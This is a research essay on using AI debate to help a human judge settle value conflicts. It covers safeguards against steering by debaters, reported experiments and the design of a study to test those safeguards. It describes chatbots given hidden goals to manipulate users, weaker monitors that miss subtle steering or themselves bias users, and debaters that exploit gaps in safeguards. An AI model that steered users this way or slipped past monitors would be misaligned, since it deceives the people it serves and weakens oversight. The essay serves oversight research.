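A debater has good reason to search for tensions in the judge's values, since finding one can win the debate, but equally good reason to leave out those that help its opponent. If the report includes every tension that either debater finds, each can supply what the other omits. However, neither will look for tensions that don't help either side win.

A separate system with no stake in the verdict could include those tensions too, though it might have leanings of its own. It would be sensible for this system to write the first draft and for both debaters to add tensions or challenge them as false. The debater arguing "no" could then use the lifeguard example to challenge the tension between a and b, and the judge would read that challenge beside the entry.

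To do this, the debaters would have to see the judge's commitments, which might help them tailor their arguments to her. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave some manipulative chatbots a profile of each user's personality and knowledge, and found no reliable gain in persuasion. This is somewhat reassuring, but the profiles contained nothing about the user's values, and the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

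That study mainly examined a third possible author, a monitor that watches the conversation and privately warns the user. The researchers had 120 people make four decisions with help from a chatbot: whom to hire, which files to share, which business plan to present and where to invest. In two of the four, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker candidate. Half of the experiment added a monitor, which ran on a weaker model than the manipulative chatbot and couldn't block its messages.

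The manipulative chatbot succeeded 65.4% of the time without the monitor and 30.4% of the time with it. But when the chatbot was honest, the monitor made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision. In simulations where AI systems played the users, a monitor no more capable than the user it was protecting worked almost as well as a much stronger one. This matters for debate because the monitor may well be less capable than the debaters.

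These results probably overstate what a monitor could do against steering in a debate about values. The researchers told the monitor to look for signs of manipulation such as false urgency, guilt and false claims of authority. A debater that politely raises only real tensions, in an order that suits its side, might show none of these signs. The monitor also did worst on hiring, the decision that most resembles weighing one value against another. It reduced the manipulator's success there by 19 points, which could be due to chance. It also too often mistook honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering, and a debate about values consists largely of such discussion.

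The monitor sometimes steered users too. In the investment task, it encouraged some users' worries about the worst case and described honest chatbots' focus on the best average return as possible manipulation, even though how much to fear a bad outcome is partly a question of values. Users rated their trust in the monitor at 3.9 out of 5 on average, which makes this kind of bias more dangerous. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a monitor might treat some value systems as more suspect than others.

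Requiring neutral reports would weaken the monitor, because a neutral report isn't supposed to recommend anything. In the simulations, the manipulator's success rate was 23 points lower when the monitor could explain its warning and suggest what to do than when it could only announce a risk. A monitor could instead limit its advice to procedure. For example, it might point out that the no side has raised b-c three times and nobody has mentioned a-b, and suggest that the judge ask about a-b, without telling her which commitment to keep.

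Some of what looks like a conflict of values is really a disagreement about facts, which two AI systems may be able to resolve before the judge reads the report. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which two systems that have given different answers stop trying to win. They look for the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, examine the evidence on it, and may adopt each other's answer. A weaker AI judge then decides. On 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, where one of the two systems had started with the right answer, the judges averaged 62.1% correct with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. With more capable judges, debate did slightly better.

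For the tension between c and d, the systems could try to find out how long the patients would live on another treatment and how many deaths prevention would avoid. If the other treatment worked just as well, ending the present one might not violate d as the judge understands it, and the tension would then disappear without her giving up either c or d.

The method would be dangerous if the two systems went on to settle the question of values. In the experiment, they ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judges for whom Jiang and colleagues report figures accepted the agreed answer in more than 99% of those cases. But the agreed answer was wrong in more than a third of all cases, which the researchers call an agreement trap. These judges were AI systems, and people might be more sceptical. Even so, two systems that agreed to put c ahead of d would in practice be choosing for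 the judge, and there would be no answer key to check their choice against. The systems should stop once they have agreed on the facts, and give the judge both halves of the conditional verdict.

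## How could the safeguards be tested, alone and together?

The case for the five rules rests on worked examples and experiments that researchers designed for other purposes. A direct test looks feasible because studies of factual debates have already tried most of its parts.

Nobody seems to have run such a test on values yet. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) came closest with their study of moral questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, but they told their AI judge to stay objective and gave it no commitments, so the debaters had no declared values to set against each other. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) compares the values expressed in AI-generated and human debates, but it analyses the texts and draws no conclusions about anyone's private commitments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* has a planned companion paper on subjective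 questions, which may provide more evidence.

### Testing one safeguard

To test whether requiring both resolutions reduces steering, researchers could show half of the judges debates under the rule and the other half debates without it. Within each half, a random draw would decide whether the yes side or the no side controls the tensions. The resulting four groups give one agenda effect with the rule and one without, and the difference between these effects is the benefit of the rule.

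The test should define control as choosing which tensions to raise, in what order and with which resolution. The debater without control can answer every point but can't raise a tension of its own. Both debaters should be copies of the same model. Each judge should see only one debate, since she can't forget a tension that an earlier debate showed her. The test also needs a dozen or more questions, in case judges' answers to one of them are unusually easy to steer.

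About a week before the debate, each judge rates perhaps 20 general statements about values without knowing which question she will get. The researchers can then see how each judge's views changed, which Horne and colleagues could only infer from differences between groups. Rating the statements may make people reluctant to change their views, so a random share of the judges should skip the rating. The researchers should also ask for a provisional verdict, because general views don't perfectly predict views on specific questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people's general beliefs about a topic matched their beliefs about a specific claim only 67% of the time, even though the claims were written to fit the general beliefs.

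The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues is the closest model for the debates themselves. When they added a rhetorical device to one side's speeches, they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the new material. A test of steering should let the opponent respond, because a debater facing a real attempt at steering would.

The other change is to have the side in control speak first in half of the debates. Judges picked the true culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Each side spoke in the same position throughout a story and there were only four stories, so two of them may simply have been easier. But if speaking first really gives such an advantage, and the side in control always speaks first, a test would show an agenda effect of 22 points even with no steering.

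Debaters also need practice under the rule. A debater trained to win would look for gaps in any safeguard, so a test with unprepared debaters would overstate how well the rule works. Liu and colleagues told their models which device to use and didn't study whether training would produce such tactics. A substitute that takes less work than training is to have the debater write many versions of its case, let AI judges pick the most effective one, and show people that version. Liu and colleagues screened their debates in a similar way, keeping a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the manipulated side and none away from it.

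Judges under the rule have more to read, so judges without it should get a debate of the same length. Otherwise, an improvement might come from the extra reading time rather than the rule.

### What to measure

Experiments on debate usually count correct verdicts. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a related score for how much an oversight method favours telling the truth over deceiving. Both measures need an answer key, which the question about the costly treatment doesn't have. Researchers could still run some debates on factual questions with known answers under each rule, to check that the rule doesn't make judges less accurate.

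Researchers can measure the agenda effect without knowing the right answers to the debates, but even a bad rule can make it low. Banning any mention of tensions between a judge's values would bring it close to zero, because judges would keep the views they came with. Deciding every debate by coin toss would do the same. Comparing each judge's verdict with the one she gives two weeks later would reveal the problem with the coin toss. To reveal the problem with the ban, researchers need to know how often judges change their values in ways they are later glad of.

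The second measure is endorsed revision. Two weeks after the debate, with no debater present, the judge sees which commitments she gave up or limited. She also sees the full list of tensions, with arguments for each resolution in random order. A revision counts as endorsed if she says she would make it again. Only asking her to rate her commitments again would not be enough, because the chatbot study by Teng and colleagues suggests that a change can last two weeks without the person having examined it.

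Invented results for 100 judges show why both measures matter:

| Rule | Agenda effect | Judges who revise a commitment | Judges who endorse the revision later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 16 points | 40 | 22 |
| Ban on raising tensions | 0 points | 2 | 1 |
| A useful safeguard | 6 points | 34 | 27 |

The ban has the lowest agenda effect but prevents 21 revisions that judges would have endorsed. The useful safeguard cuts the revisions that judges later regret or doubt from 18 to 7 and adds 5 that they endorse.

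A judge might endorse a revision only because a debater steered her into it. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the agenda effect from the verdicts at two weeks. If the verdicts still differ according to which side had control, even after the judges have read everything, their endorsements partly reflect the steering. A group that sees no debate should answer the same questions on both occasions, to show how often people change their minds unprompted.

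Safeguards can also raise false alarms. A report might flag a tension between two compatible commitments, or cross-examination might make an honest debater look evasive. Researchers could measure the first error by planting a few false tensions in the debates and counting how many judges give up a commitment because of them. They could measure the second by including debates in which each side presents the tensions even-handedly and checking whether cross-examination makes judges distrust either side.

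More checking can increase false alarms. For factual claims, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proves that each extra check guards against accepting a false claim but gives a true one another chance to fail. If total effort is fixed, adding checks also leaves less effort for each one. If a reviewer handles each check correctly 97% of the time, a true claim has an 86% chance of surviving five checks and a 63% chance of surviving fifteen. The proof covers only statements that are definitely true or false. A claim that two of the judge's commitments conflict in a given case comes close to meeting that condition once she has said what she means by them, but a claim about which one she should give up does not.

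Researchers could also ask judges, after they vote, whether they noticed any steering. In the detective-story experiment, only 30% of participants could identify the side that had used a manipulative device. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognizing the bias may lead people to discount the argument. But participants were asked after they had given their verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

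### How many judges?

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. To compare two shares of yes verdicts, p₁ and p₂, the number of judges in each group is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Among philosophers, 62% accepted the doctrine of double effect under one order and 46% under the other. With these shares, the formula gives 148 judges per group, or about 150.

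Showing that a safeguard works takes many more. The researchers then compare two agenda effects, each of which is already a difference between two uncertain shares. If a rule halves the gap, from 16 points to 8 (58% against 50%), the quantity to detect is only 8 points. The formula now adds the p(1 − p) terms for all four groups and divides by 0.08²:

n = 7.85 × (0.236 + 0.248 + 0.244 + 0.250) / 0.0064 ≈ 1,200

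| What the researchers want to show | Judges per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 16-point agenda effect exists | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| A safeguard removes all of it | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| A safeguard halves it | 1,200 | 4 | 4,800 |
| A safeguard removes a quarter of it | 4,800 | 4 | 19,200 |

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how imprecise a smaller study would be. With 369 people, the margin of error on their result, converted to an agenda effect, runs from about 6 to 28 points. Each of the four devices they tested seemed to help the side that used it, but no single result was statistically significant. Testing five safeguards on a few hundred people would probably give similarly imprecise results.

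Asking judges to rate how strongly they favour each answer, instead of just asking for a yes or no, would reduce the number of judges needed. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 760 judges per group would be enough to show that a rule halves the gap. Researchers would need to recruit extra judges to allow for dropout. In the study by Teng and colleagues, 47 of the 53 people returned after two weeks. At that rate, researchers would need to start with about 1,350 judges to end with 1,200. If two-thirds dropped out, as in the transplant experiments, they would need to start with 3,600.

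These tests would be affordable. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, so 4,800 sessions would cost around $22,000 in basic pay, though the debates described here would take longer. They also paid a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict. Researchers can't offer that bonus in a test on values, so they would need another way to keep judges attentive, such as asking them questions about what the debaters said.

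### Could AI judges stand in for people?

AI judges would make all of these numbers easy to reach. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models, so the two kinds of judge can be compared. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recorded what the judges believed beforehand and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

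Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Among 80 people who heard a single consultant, accuracy didn't improve, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

AI judges gave mixed results. Without any assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. The results may be mixed partly because the larger models already knew most of the answers and had little to gain from a debate.

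A test of the safeguards would have to assign commitments to its AI judges, so the results with assigned beliefs matter more. Of 45 people who began with a false general belief, 9 judged the specific claim correctly before the debate and 20 did afterwards. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold such beliefs, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given similar instructions, improved from 4% to 20%. If AI judges hold assigned commitments more firmly than people hold real ones, debaters in the test will rarely manage to steer them, and the safeguards will look unnecessary.

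The comparison is limited because it concerns facts, and the researchers wrote the statements without having experts check them. They instructed the models to answer from the assigned belief but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and some models may have had trouble doing both. Several of the judges are also much less capable than the best models available now.

By contrast, Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges personas modelled on people's backgrounds and their beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for people. That would be a reason to use them as supervisors, but a stand-in for people has to make the same mistakes they do, so a judge that is harder to steer than people can't be used to measure how far people can be steered.

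The result can also depend on which model is the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, switching from consultancy to debate cut the error rate by 7.4 percentage points with judges from the Qwen family, but by only 1.2 points with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Even the direction of a bias can differ between judges. The AI judge used by Carro and colleagues favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns, while the people in the detective-story experiment seemed to favour the first. A rule about speaking order that looked helpful with that AI judge might therefore do harm with people.

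The final comparison needs human judges, but AI judges are still useful for preparation. They can find confusing instructions, screen thousands of transcripts for ones in which a debater seems to steer the judge, and give the debaters practice.

### Which rule affects which lever

A debater can steer the judge by choosing which tensions to raise, what order to raise them in, and which resolution to offer, or by leading the judge through a series of small steps. No single safeguard deals with all four methods. The entries below are judgments based on the health-service example and the indirect evidence, and an experiment could overturn any of them.

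| Safeguard | Order | Choice of tensions | Resolution offered | Small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Blocks | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Weakens |
| Both resolutions argued | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Weakens | Weakens |
| Protected core commitments | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Cross-examination between debaters | Leaves alone | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Report without a recommendation | Blocks, if the judge reads it all before answering | Weakens | Weakens | Leaves alone |

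"Blocks" means that neither side can gain from the lever, although an individual judge's answer may still depend on the order she happened to get. Protection weakens every lever, but only if the judge has protected a commitment that matters to the verdict. Cross-examination would also weaken the effect of order if the judge could withdraw her concessions at the end.

Three of the safeguards limit a debater's ability to exploit the choice of which tensions to raise, but none prevents it. Two of the three, cross-examination and the report, depend on someone noticing that a tension has been left out. A combination of safeguards could therefore still fail if both debaters and the report's author overlook the same tension.

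### Rules that help each other and rules that clash

Random order and a full report work well together. The report adds tensions that neither side submitted. In the health-service debate, these could include the tension between saving the most lives (c) and not withdrawing treatment (d). Random order protects judges who settle each tension as they reach it, despite being told to read everything first.

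Cross-examination could improve the duty to argue both resolutions. A debater may write a weak argument for the resolution that goes against its interest. Its opponent could ask a copy of that debater, made before the debater was given a side, for the best argument it knows for the same resolution. If the copy's argument is clearly better, the judge should read it instead.

Protecting a commitment clashes with the duty to argue for every way to resolve a conflict. Suppose the judge protects d, and the yes side raises the conflict between c and d. The duty requires an argument for giving up d, and the protection forbids one. If the duty takes priority, the protection does little. If the protection takes priority, the judge reads only the case for giving up c in the conflict that decides the verdict, and may think less of c than she would have after reading both cases.

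A compromise is to let the debaters argue for limiting d but not for abandoning it. The report could present the case for abandoning d separately, for the judge to read after she has voted. If it convinced her, she could stop protecting d in later debates, but the current verdict would still depend on what she had chosen to protect.

Random order and cross-examination also conflict, because an honest answer about what a debater left out may bring up a tension long before its turn. Organisers can avoid this by holding the cross-examination about omissions before the order is drawn and adding any tensions it reveals to the list.

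Testing every combination would be impractical. Five rules that can each be on or off make 32 combinations, or 64 groups if each combination is tested with each side controlling the agenda. Confirming even one suspected clash between rules would take many judges. If one rule leaves an 8-point agenda effect and adding another raises it to 12, detecting the increase takes about 4,800 judges in each of four groups. Researchers would do better to compare a whole package of safeguards with no safeguards. If the package cut the effect from 16 points to 4, about 530 judges per group would be enough to show it. They could then remove the most expensive rule and see whether the benefit remains.

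### The judge's time

A package also has to be short enough for people to use. The estimates below assume three tensions, a reading speed of 240 words a minute, 15 seconds to rate a commitment and 20 seconds to review a concession.

| Task | Amount | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the debate | 900 words | 4 |
| Rating commitments beforehand | 20 statements | 5 |
| Reading arguments for both resolutions | 900 words | 4 |
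| Reading cross-examination answers | 400 words | 2 |
| Reading the report | 300 words | 1 |
| Reviewing concessions at the end | 10 concessions | 3 |

The total is 19 minutes, about five times as long as the debate alone, not counting time to think. Randomizing the order adds no time. With ten tensions instead of three, the arguments for both resolutions would grow to 3,000 words, and the whole procedure would take about half an hour.

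This matters most if organisers use the verdicts to train AI systems, which may take very many debates. At $18 an hour, the rate that Liu and colleagues paid, 100,000 debates would cost about $110,000 without safeguards and $560,000 with all of them. Organisers could apply all the safeguards to a random tenth of the debates and only the cheap rules to the rest. If debaters couldn't tell which debates had all the safeguards, they would have some reason to argue as if every debate did. But debaters would still gain from steering in the other nine-tenths, so organisers would have to give the verdicts from the debates with all the safeguards extra weight in training.
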